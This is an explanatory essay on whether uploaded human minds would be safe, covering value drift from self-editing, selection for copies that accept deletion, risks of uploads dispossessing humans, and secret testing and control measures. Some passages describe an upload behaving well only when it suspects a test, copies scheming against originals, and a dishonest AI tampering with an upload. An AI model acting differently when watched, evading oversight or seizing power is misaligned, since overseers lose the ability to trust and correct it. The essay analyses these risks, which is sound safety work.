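Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine. Their families still recognise them, and the gambling usually stops when they come off the drug. An upload of Greta whose dopamine receptors were all slightly too sensitive might develop a similar compulsion while keeping her memories and sense of humour. It might gamble with her son's inheritance, and there would be no drug to withdraw.

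The errors that endanger other people are small ones that affect an upload's judgement or sympathy but leave it competent. Many other errors would be less dangerous. An upload too confused to hold a conversation, for example, can't do others much harm, and its builders would know that something was wrong. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg worries about such uploads for their own sake. He says flawed early scans might lead to brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of", and that it might be unethical to switch them off.

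Researchers could find some of these errors by testing the upload against the original. Since scanning destroys the brain, they would have to collect the original's answers beforehand. Suppose Greta makes 200 difficult choices about money, promises and other people's needs, then makes them all again a month later. If she chooses the same way in 180 cases, a good upload should be expected to match her in about 180, and one that matches her in only 140 is probably a poor copy.

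An error in the update rules wouldn't show up on the first day, because it would affect the upload only as the upload learned. Researchers might have to watch for a subjective year. At five times human speed, that would take about ten weeks and cost about $95 million at late-2026 chip rental prices. Even then they would struggle to tell the effects of an error from ordinary change, since the living Greta would also have changed in a year, and the upload would have had to get used to being an upload as well.

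### Editing oneself

People already change themselves through education, therapy and drugs, but an upload might be able to adjust its own brain directly. It would then judge each further edit with a mind that earlier edits had shaped.

Suppose that worrying about strangers distracts Greta from her work, so she reduces her concern for them by 1 percent. The new Greta likes the result and does it again. After 200 edits, her concern has fallen to

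0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent of what it was, though no version of her ever approved a cut of more than 1 percent. If each edit had instead moved her concern up or down by 1 percent at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the total change would typically be about 14 percent. Small edits are most dangerous when something keeps pushing them in the same direction.

Competition for work could change an uploaded person's aims. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes uploads that must keep up with their rivals' productivity to afford the computers they run on. If an edit raises productivity but might also alter an upload's values or drive it mad, uploads that accept it could replace those that refuse. Shulman fears that the eventual population might have nothing that earlier humans and uploads would value.

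However, people tend to protect what they care about. A mother who loves her son would refuse a pill that made her stop loving him, however pleasant her life would be afterwards, and her upload would have the same reason to refuse such an edit. But she could protect only the concerns she has clearly in mind, and only from effects she can foresee. According to a 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, people are vague about their most abstract values, so the ability to change them would at first make values much more varied. Selection would then favour minds that didn't change their values at random, and would later favour minds whose values led them to reproduce.

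It is uncertain how much of its own mind an upload could edit. Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks. Shulman expects most alterations to leave uploads impaired or mentally ill, but thinks experimenters could find useful ones by trying many on copies and deleting the failures.

One safeguard is to save a copy from before the first edit and wake it to review each later edit. The first Greta would compare the 200th version with herself and see a loss of 87 percent, instead of the 1 percent lost in a single edit. But she might also block changes for the better, and few 52-year-olds would give their 18-year-old selves a veto over their lives. A gentler rule would let the saved copy delay an edit and ask for reasons, but not forbid it.

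### Thousands of years apart

In Hanson's scenario, people with bodies live off their investments while uploads do nearly all the work. He hopes that uploads would be reluctant to seize those investments because both groups would depend on the same laws, banks and governments and would keep up personal ties with each other. Bryan Caplan replies on Econlib that even a small risk adds up when generations of uploads pass quickly. He estimates that a 0.5 percent chance of uploads dispossessing humanity in each generation would amount to around 40 percent per calendar year.

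If the risk per generation is *p* and *n* generations pass, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Caplan's 40 percent figure requires about 100 generations a year. With 25-year generations, uploads would have to run at 2,500 times human speed. The table shows the results for lower speeds.

| Speed factor | Generations per calendar year | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years |
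|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 18% | 87% |

Caplan also expects the risk to rise over time. In a separate Econlib assessment of Hanson's book, he says that fast uploads would develop their own identity and social network within a few of their own generations, which could lead to genocidal conflict. They would vastly outnumber people with bodies, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Caplan makes this prediction only for uploads that are psychologically like people. He thinks employers would choose to copy robot-like workers instead, which would leave people with bodies in charge.

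In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that he offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and can say little about what happens after the first year or two. This does not rebut Caplan's argument. A better objection is that the formula gives every generation the same risk, regardless of what happened before. Courts and treaties that had lasted twenty generations might be sturdier than new ones. Uploads would also need physical force to seize land and factories, and they would have to wait for it to arrive. If such physical events are the main danger, the risk depends more on calendar years than on generations. The 0.5 percent figure is also only an illustration, and the true risk could be far lower or higher.

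Uploads that run very fast can't keep close ties with people who have bodies, so they could become a separate people without attacking anyone. At 1,000 times human speed, Greta would live through 7,000 subjective years while Paul grew from 11 to 18. If she slowed to human speed to talk to him for an hour a day, those hours would make up about 0.004 percent of her experience. To spend even 1 percent of her subjective life at his pace, she would have to run at human speed for 91 percent of each day, which would lower her average to about 91 times human speed.

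A legal speed limit of 5 or 10 times human speed would prevent most of this separation. With present hardware, inspectors could enforce it fairly easily, because a hall of chips using megawatts of power is hard to hide. Enforcement would be much harder if the hardware for an upload could fit in a cupboard. Any company or country that broke the limit would also gain an advantage in work that is mostly thinking.

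### Selection among copies

Hanson suggested in 1994 that cheap copying might make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force in history again. In *The Age of Em*, he calls all the copies of one original person a "clan" and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He expects "spurs" to do most of the work. An upload makes these copies at the start of a working day, and they retire or end when the day is over. Many of their tasks take a subjective hour. Anyone who refused to let their copies end so soon would find it hard to compete in such an economy.

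Shulman explains why employers would value uploads that accept deletion. They could save an upload when it was most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy before it got tired. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold. Employers could also train thousands of copies by different methods and keep only the best. Some uploads might accept deletion because they expected to live on in another copy, and others because, like soldiers, they valued a cause above their own lives. Shulman calls a group of uploads that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism.

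A small example shows how fast such people could take over. Suppose the available computers have room for 1,000 uploads. Ten of them accept deletion and 990 refuse it. Those who accept earn twice as much from the same hardware, so with each round of copying their number doubles relative to the others, while the total stays at 1,000. After *n* rounds, their share is

2<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 99)

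| Round | Accept deletion | Refuse deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 |
| 2 | 39 | 961 |
| 4 | 139 | 861 |
| 6 | 393 | 607 |
| 8 | 721 | 279 |
| 10 | 912 | 88 |

In this example, people who accept deletion become the majority because those who refuse lose their places, not because anyone changes their mind. If accepting deletion raised earnings by only 10 percent, this would still happen, but it would take 49 rounds instead of seven.

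Other traits could spread along with the willingness to be deleted. Suppose that 80 percent of uploads who refuse deletion would make sacrifices for outsiders, but only 50 percent of those who accept it would. In ten rounds, the share of the whole population willing to make such sacrifices would fall from 80 percent to 53 percent. The share would rise if those who accept deletion were the more generous group. Hanson expects the most productive uploads to be conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, so they seem unlikely to be tyrannical.

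Shulman's most alarming example is a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. People who value their own lives would see those deaths as a disaster. A superorganism might see them as no worse than its routine daily deletions, since it could replace its members later.

Hanson disputes much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that evolution and business have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. Copies of a single generalist would also be worse at each job than specialists, and nobody may be able to merge the specialists' skills back into one mind. Hanson thinks ordinary property rights and contracts could achieve most of the gains. Before copying itself, an upload could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. Selection would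 still favour people who accept such terms, but Hanson thinks it would be much weaker than selection for total devotion.

He is probably right that superorganisms would not grow to include everyone, but weaker selection still works over enough rounds. Cost is a stronger reason for doubt, because no employer would start a copy to do an hour's work at $54,000 an hour. Selection of this kind can't begin until hardware is far cheaper.

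If that happens, governments could try to limit copying. Hanson thinks this would take strong worldwide surveillance, which is hard to manage. Shulman adds that a country that allowed free copying might outgrow the others and force them to follow. He proposes that rival governments staff joint inspection teams with uploads from each side. Any inspector could raise the alarm, and outgoing messages would be short and public. Regular resets would stop the inspectors from using what they had learned against the country they inspected, but the inspectors would have to accept repeated deletion.

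### Choosing people and sharing control

Shulman recommends selecting and testing the first uploads carefully, in the hope that later ones will inherit their good character. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer and 20 of them would abuse great power. A screening process catches 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the rest. It accepts 884 people, of whom only two are dangerous. But if power would corrupt half of the volunteers, the same process would accept 500 people, and 50 of them would be dangerous. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because no volunteer has ever had an upload's powers. Scanning many different people, who could restrain one another, would be safer than making a million copies of the one who scored best.

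After the scan, researchers could watch copies of the upload in staged situations, such as an apparent chance to steal money. Hanson expects uploads in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation, and thinks this would make them especially loyal. The suspicion would deter misbehavior, but it would also make the tests less informative. An upload that behaved well only because it suspected a test might stop once it had good evidence that a situation was real.

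Uploads also need protection from the people who run them. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) treats a person as extremely vulnerable when they need something that only one other party can provide and that party is free to withhold it. An upload depends in this way on whoever controls its computer. Chomanski compares this to raising a child with an implant that lets the guardian change the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. The implant would be harmless if everyone were perfectly just, but among real people its safety depends on institutions. Chomanski favours several competing institutions over a single central one.

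Having many competing hosts conflicts with the other remedies. Dearnaley wants a legal system that no upload can outwit, and Shulman thinks only some form of global governance could control the evolutionary pressures. An authority that strong could also abuse every upload at once. Competition would let uploads leave a bad host, but hosts might also seek business by offering employers the cheapest and most obedient copies. Governments could combine the two approaches by allowing many hosts but making them all follow a few common rules, including the right of uploads to move.

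### What safeguards could do to the upload

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making a conscious emulation safe could involve wronging it in at least ten ways. Their example is Emma, whom a fictional company builds around 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't an upload of any one person. She begins as an incoherent average of the volunteers' brains and passes through states like dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, the company makes her believe that she has escaped, offers her fake chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies, and erases her memory and adjusts her brain whenever she chooses badly. After about 10 million subjective years of this, copies of Emma go through another 10 billion years of testing before the company sells her.

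Six of the ten wrongs correspond closely to safeguards for uploads:

| Safeguard | Possible wrong |
|---|---|
| Secret tests and monitoring | Deception, surveillance |
| Adjusting the upload's motives | Brainwashing |
| Resetting to a saved state | Destruction |
| Limits on speed and self-improvement | Stunting |
| Keeping the upload on a secure computer | Confinement |

The other four are creating Emma for the company's purposes, making her suffer, exploiting her work and denying her a political voice.

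Bradley and Saad consider several defences the company might offer for harming Emma. It could argue that it gives her enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. They reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: you can't excuse punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported their pay rise. Pleasure for one copy also does nothing for a copy the company has deleted. The company might plead self-defence, but it created the danger, and many of the versions it deleted were too confused to threaten anyone. It might also say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they feared.

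Engineering Emma's consent doesn't work either, because the engineering would itself need consent, and nobody can give informed consent while being thoroughly deceived. Bradley and Saad conclude that people should delay creating such minds until they have dealt with these problems, but not that ethical alignment is impossible. One of Dearnaley's readers would edit and control an uploaded human if humanity's survival depended on it, but admits that the idea is dystopian.

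Greta's case is easier than Emma's in some ways. A good scan of one adult should produce a coherent mind from the start, so her builders wouldn't need millions of years of trial and error. The limits on her could also be milder. A law could bar all uploads equally from thinking at 1,000 times human speed or copying themselves. This would take away less than a prison does, because the living Greta couldn't do either. Secret tests, forced edits and deletion are much harder to defend, because they would be serious wrongs against any adult.

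Unlike Emma, Greta could also consent before the scan. Volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes agree in advance that researchers may mislead them, and Greta could accept a year of staged tests on similar terms. But those volunteers can leave. If the upload asked for the tests to stop, the researchers would have to either release someone they didn't yet trust or keep experimenting on a person who had refused. And if the upload isn't the same person as Greta, it never consented to the tests.

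## Whether emulated people would be safer than other advanced AI

An upload could go wrong in many ways and still be safer than what people would otherwise build. The usual alternative is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, trained on data rather than copied from a brain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that developers are not on track to learn how to align such a system before somebody builds one, and that humanity might never recover from building a misaligned one. Some people who share this worry hope uploads could come first.

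### The case for uploading first

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes emulations as a relatively known quantity. An AI could have a far wider range of goals than animals or people do, and most goals would leave no room for us if a powerful enough system pursued them. An emulation would start with human goals. Governments could also design safeguards for emulations before the technology arrived, because we already know roughly how people behave. Salamon also acknowledged that human values have a downside, showing a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate it.

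An upload could also explain itself in terms we understand. If Greta's upload said she refused a request because of her son, her builders would know what she meant. She might lie, but people have a lot of practice catching each other's lies.

Uploads might also give safety researchers more time. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its rivals, as Salamon says the United States was with the nuclear bomb, and its uploads run at 1,000 times human speed:

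4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

The uploads could spend those years designing a safe AI before anyone else could carelessly build an unsafe one. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion of a plan by a researcher who goes by davidad, raises a similar possibility. Somebody could upload safety researchers and run them faster, instead of slowing AI down or making the researchers more productive.

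Salamon expects a world of uploads to be a temporary stage on the way to more powerful AI, because uploaded researchers could design AGI sooner than living ones. Salamon thinks this stage would probably improve our chances, but is much less sure that anyone can make emulation arrive before other advanced AI.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats a faster copy of a person as proof that a more capable agent can share a less capable one's aims, but adds that the copy might scheme against the original if the original mistreated it. When announcing Eon's fly, Andregg promised that a good human upload would keep up with AI and be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions".

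Both arguments are about alignment with one person, and leave open whom to trust with power.

Other supporters rank a moratorium on superintelligence first, uploads second and trained superintelligence last. Some who accept this ranking still think augmented uploads would probably cause a catastrophe, and expect them to give humanity only a few more years.

### Dangerous parts of a brain

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a faithful emulation would be mostly aligned and probably worth the risk. Its objection is to the research needed to build one:

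1. Researchers will learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole one.
2. Some of those parts, such as the machinery for learning, will be powerful on their own.
3. AI companies will copy the powerful parts, enlarge them and train them.
4. The resulting AI will have some of the brain's abilities without whatever makes people care about each other.

Suppose a project has emulated a mouse and plans to emulate a monkey next. A rival could take the emulated cortex, make it a thousand times larger and train it to do office work. The rival would have no reason to keep the circuits that made the mouse look after its young. The essay therefore predicts that research would do harm at every stage between solving about 5 percent and 95 percent of the problem, and that most projects would stall in that range.

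Modellers could make this worse by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. A replacement part that works is easier to train than one that works the way the human part did. The essay describes a hypothetical upload that behaves like a person for 30 seconds but gradually becomes alien as its artificial learning rules take over.

Some organisations are already looking for the brain's methods. Andregg says one use of emulation is to discover the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented". *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade studying how the brain produces experience, thought and intelligent behaviour.

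People who work on emulation doubt that it would help AI much. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg reasoned that emulation requires reproducing what neurons do, which need not reveal how a network of them thinks. A commenter on the net-harm essay makes a similar point about language models, whose developers can read every number inside them and still don't understand how they work. The essayist replies that a company could use a copied cortex as a component without understanding it.

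The same commenter argues that AI companies are improving their models quickly enough without using anything learned from brains. The author replies that emulations can outthink trained AI and save anyone only if they have an important ability it lacks, and that companies will want any such ability before the emulation is finished.

This argument is strong against people who hope uploads will be cleverer than AI, but weaker against those who want uploads because they would be trustworthy, since an AI company would have little reason to copy something like a mouse's maternal feelings. Even a trustworthy upload would have to learn, though, and a company would probably want to copy its learning rules most.

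Some brain research may be safer than the rest. Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's wiring could help with AI safety. Another commenter defends this view by distinguishing the cortex from the parts of the brain that produce innate drives. The cortex uses a fairly uniform learning method, and scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on it, so AI companies would learn little from a complete wiring map. The drives come from a few thousand groups of neurons, some of which track things like loneliness. Laboratories work out about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A wiring map could show which ones to study first, and engineers might use the results to give an AI something like compassion.

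*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also suggests inferring people's reward functions, the signals that determine which outcomes a brain seeks. Engineers could then keep the useful ones and leave out aggression and the desire for power. This would not require a finished upload, but it would give up one advantage of uploading, which is that we know from experience how whole people behave. Nobody has seen how compassion works without the drives that normally accompany it.

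The commenter who defends wiring maps still agrees with the essay's main claim that a project aimed at complete human emulation would probably do harm.

### Too late and too expensive

As of late 2026, trained AI is far ahead of emulation. Companies sell models that write software and do research, while the connectome that Google published in September covers about 166,000 neurons of a male fly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that human emulations would probably arrive too long after AGI and cost too much to affect how the AI transition turns out.

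The essay estimates that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, they could run about 2,000 emulations. One percent of them could run 20, which at five times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 people working around the clock. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

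These figures weaken Salamon's argument about lead time. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives 20 subjective years instead of 4,000. The lead also has to be over the companies that train AI, and no emulation project is ahead of them. At the workshop Wiley describes, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, said that using emulation to keep up with AI was like helping horses compete with cars.

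The 2026 essay also assumes that living people with AI tools could do the oversight work that people want from uploads. This is probably true of work that many people can share. At late-2026 chip prices, an hour of one upload costs at least $54,000, enough to pay 270 professionals $200 each. They could check far more AI-written code than one upload could, even if the upload ran at five times human speed.

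The assumption is less reliable when one person has to think a problem through. If a decision is due tomorrow, an upload running at five times human speed has five days to consider it. The extra days would seldom help more than the advice of 270 experts. But at 1,000 times human speed, the upload would have almost three years, and no group of living people could make up for that. The essay's assumption looks sound on present hardware but might fail on much faster machines.

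It could also fail if people can't trust the AI that helps build the upload. An upload could check an AI using its own judgement, whereas a second AI may have the same faults as the first. But on the essay's timetable, AI would do most of the science behind the emulation and write much of its software, so a dishonest AI could tamper with the upload. The upload would be an independent check only if people could verify it themselves or build it without such an AI, which might take decades.

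Emulations could still matter if AGI already existed and governments stopped anyone from building something more powerful. Uploads would then have to arrive before the agreement broke down. The essay estimates how much it would help to spend $100 million on emulation before AGI. The money might bring uploads forward by *Δ* = 0.3 months. If the agreement has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and building an upload takes *T* months, the chance that the earlier date makes the difference is about

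*h* *Δ* e<sup>−*hT*</sup>

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*. For *T* = 12 it comes to 0.9 percent, and the essay assumes 0.3 percent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It then guesses that there is a 10 percent chance that uploads are useful at all, and a 10 percent chance that a moratorium is possible if they are. It also supposes that getting uploads in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points:

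0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

According to the essay, reducing the risk by three in a million is probably not worth $100 million. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that reduction would prevent 24,000 expected deaths, at about $4,000 each. That is cheap compared with most medical spending, though there may be better ways to reduce the same risk. The result also depends on three guesses of 10 percent, each of which could easily be several times too high or too low.

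If a moratorium began before AGI, emulation would probably take decades, because researchers would lack the AI that makes the essay's fast schedule possible. The 2025 proposal for an international agreement would halt the development of superintelligence until people can do it safely, which might allow enough time to develop emulation. Some supporters of a ban would fund emulation in the meantime. The net-harm essay objects that this would in effect be AI research, and that its discoveries would make the ban harder to maintain.

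### Trusting a person in a strange position

A trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy as an upload, since power, editing and competition could change how the upload behaved. The 2026 essay adds that small errors in the brain model could leave an upload "effectively drunk or insane". It also questions whether human origins would make an upload easier to trust than a trained AI. Developers can see far more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a brain, and they will have spent much more effort testing and aligning AI by the time uploads exist.

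An upload would be software too, so researchers could record all its activity. Salamon suggests restarting an upload to test it again and giving it a carefully chosen role in a larger organisation. Researchers could not work out what an upload intended just by recording every neural spike, as they can't predict what a language model will do just by reading every number in it. They could draw on their knowledge of human motives to understand an upload, but they have years of practice with language models and none yet with uploads.

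Knowledge of human motives helps only if the upload works like a person. In the discussion of davidad's plan, one participant contrasts human systems with "humanish" ones, which seem human but work differently inside. The participant suggests testing whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as the biological brain's, perhaps by silencing the same neurons in both. Another participant worries that a network trained only to predict brain activity could pass ordinary tests and then behave unpredictably in a new situation.

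Thorough testing raises a moral problem, because the tests might deceive or harm the upload. Bradley and Saad don't think saving backups solves this. Backups might prevent some versions from being destroyed, but only by creating more beings that somebody must look after or eventually delete.

Even a kind upload could make a terrible mistake. Some opponents imagine a superintelligent upload that runs for millions of subjective years and accidentally kills everyone in a physics experiment. A one-in-a-million risk each subjective year adds up to 63 percent over a million years. Defenders answer that such a mind would become better at avoiding mistakes. If the yearly risk halved every thousand years, the total risk would never exceed about 0.2 percent.

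Defenders would also upload several people so that no one person's values dominate. But each extra upload could cause an accident, so the uploads would need a way to stop one another's dangerous experiments. At five times human speed, a million subjective years would take 200,000 calendar years, so the danger of such an accident depends on much faster hardware.

### Theft, hacking and open research

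Anyone who stole an upload's file could run a copy of that person. The thief could question the copy, threaten it or make it work, and restart it whenever it refused. A hacker might also alter the upload of a trusted safety researcher so that it approved a dangerous AI.

The size of the file would offer some protection against theft at first. Copying 3.5 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than three days, and the thief would then need about 20,000 chips to run the upload. Better hardware would remove much of this protection.

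Eckersley and Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can prevent others from using their computers. It is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal, because a government that seized enough computers could quickly create a huge workforce of loyal uploads.

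Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The 2026 essay's chip estimates support this. All the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 uploads at the end of 2026 and 5,000 a year later. If emulation arrived only after computing capacity grew another thousandfold, there could soon be millions of uploads.

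They suggest more tentatively that people should scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that more emulations exist at the start. People could store the scans and run them all once the models worked, provided the scans had captured enough molecular detail. This would presumably make it harder for one upload and its copies to gain control.

Security also affects whether researchers should publish their work. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if owners can secure the computers that run it, but perhaps more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open science and free software. Outsiders could then look for flaws in the code, and no single company would control the technology.

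The net-harm essay's argument supports the opposite conclusion, because publishing a method for emulating cortex would also give it to AI companies. Keeping the method secret would be hard, since according to the essay a large project would probably leak before it produced a human emulation. Researchers could publish their security software and fidelity tests but withhold the update rules. Other scientists would then be unable to check those rules, which are the part of the model most likely to be wrong.

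### What evidence could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree partly about facts that experiments or events could reveal.

| Question | Would support pursuing emulation | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do partial copies make AI more powerful? | Accurate models of mouse cortex add nothing useful to trained AI | A learning rule taken from cortex lets AI learn from much less data |
| Could emulation arrive in time? | A lasting moratorium, or an emulated mouse that learns | Superintelligence comes first |
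| Do emulations keep their original character? | Emulated animals keep their habits and attachments for years | They change in ways the living animals don't |
| Can owners keep them secure? | Important computers withstand years of determined attacks | Thieves repeatedly take AI models or computing time |

Testing whether partial copies help AI could cause the harm, because by the time anyone reported that a learning rule improved AI, the rule would already exist. The net-harm essay says its conclusion would need reconsidering if partial copies proved hard to exploit. It also says a race to finish an upload might be worth supporting if another group had already discovered the brain's learning methods but had not yet turned them into a dangerous AI.

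The author and the defender of wiring maps also disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. The author thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and says, as a rough example, that shortening a 30-year pause by two years would not be worth a 0.1 percent better chance of solving alignment. The defender puts the chance of such a long wait below half, but thinks a basic map of a human brain, perhaps in 2040 or 2050, could still be useful. If AGI arrives within a few years, emulation research will have little time either to speed up AI or to make it safer.
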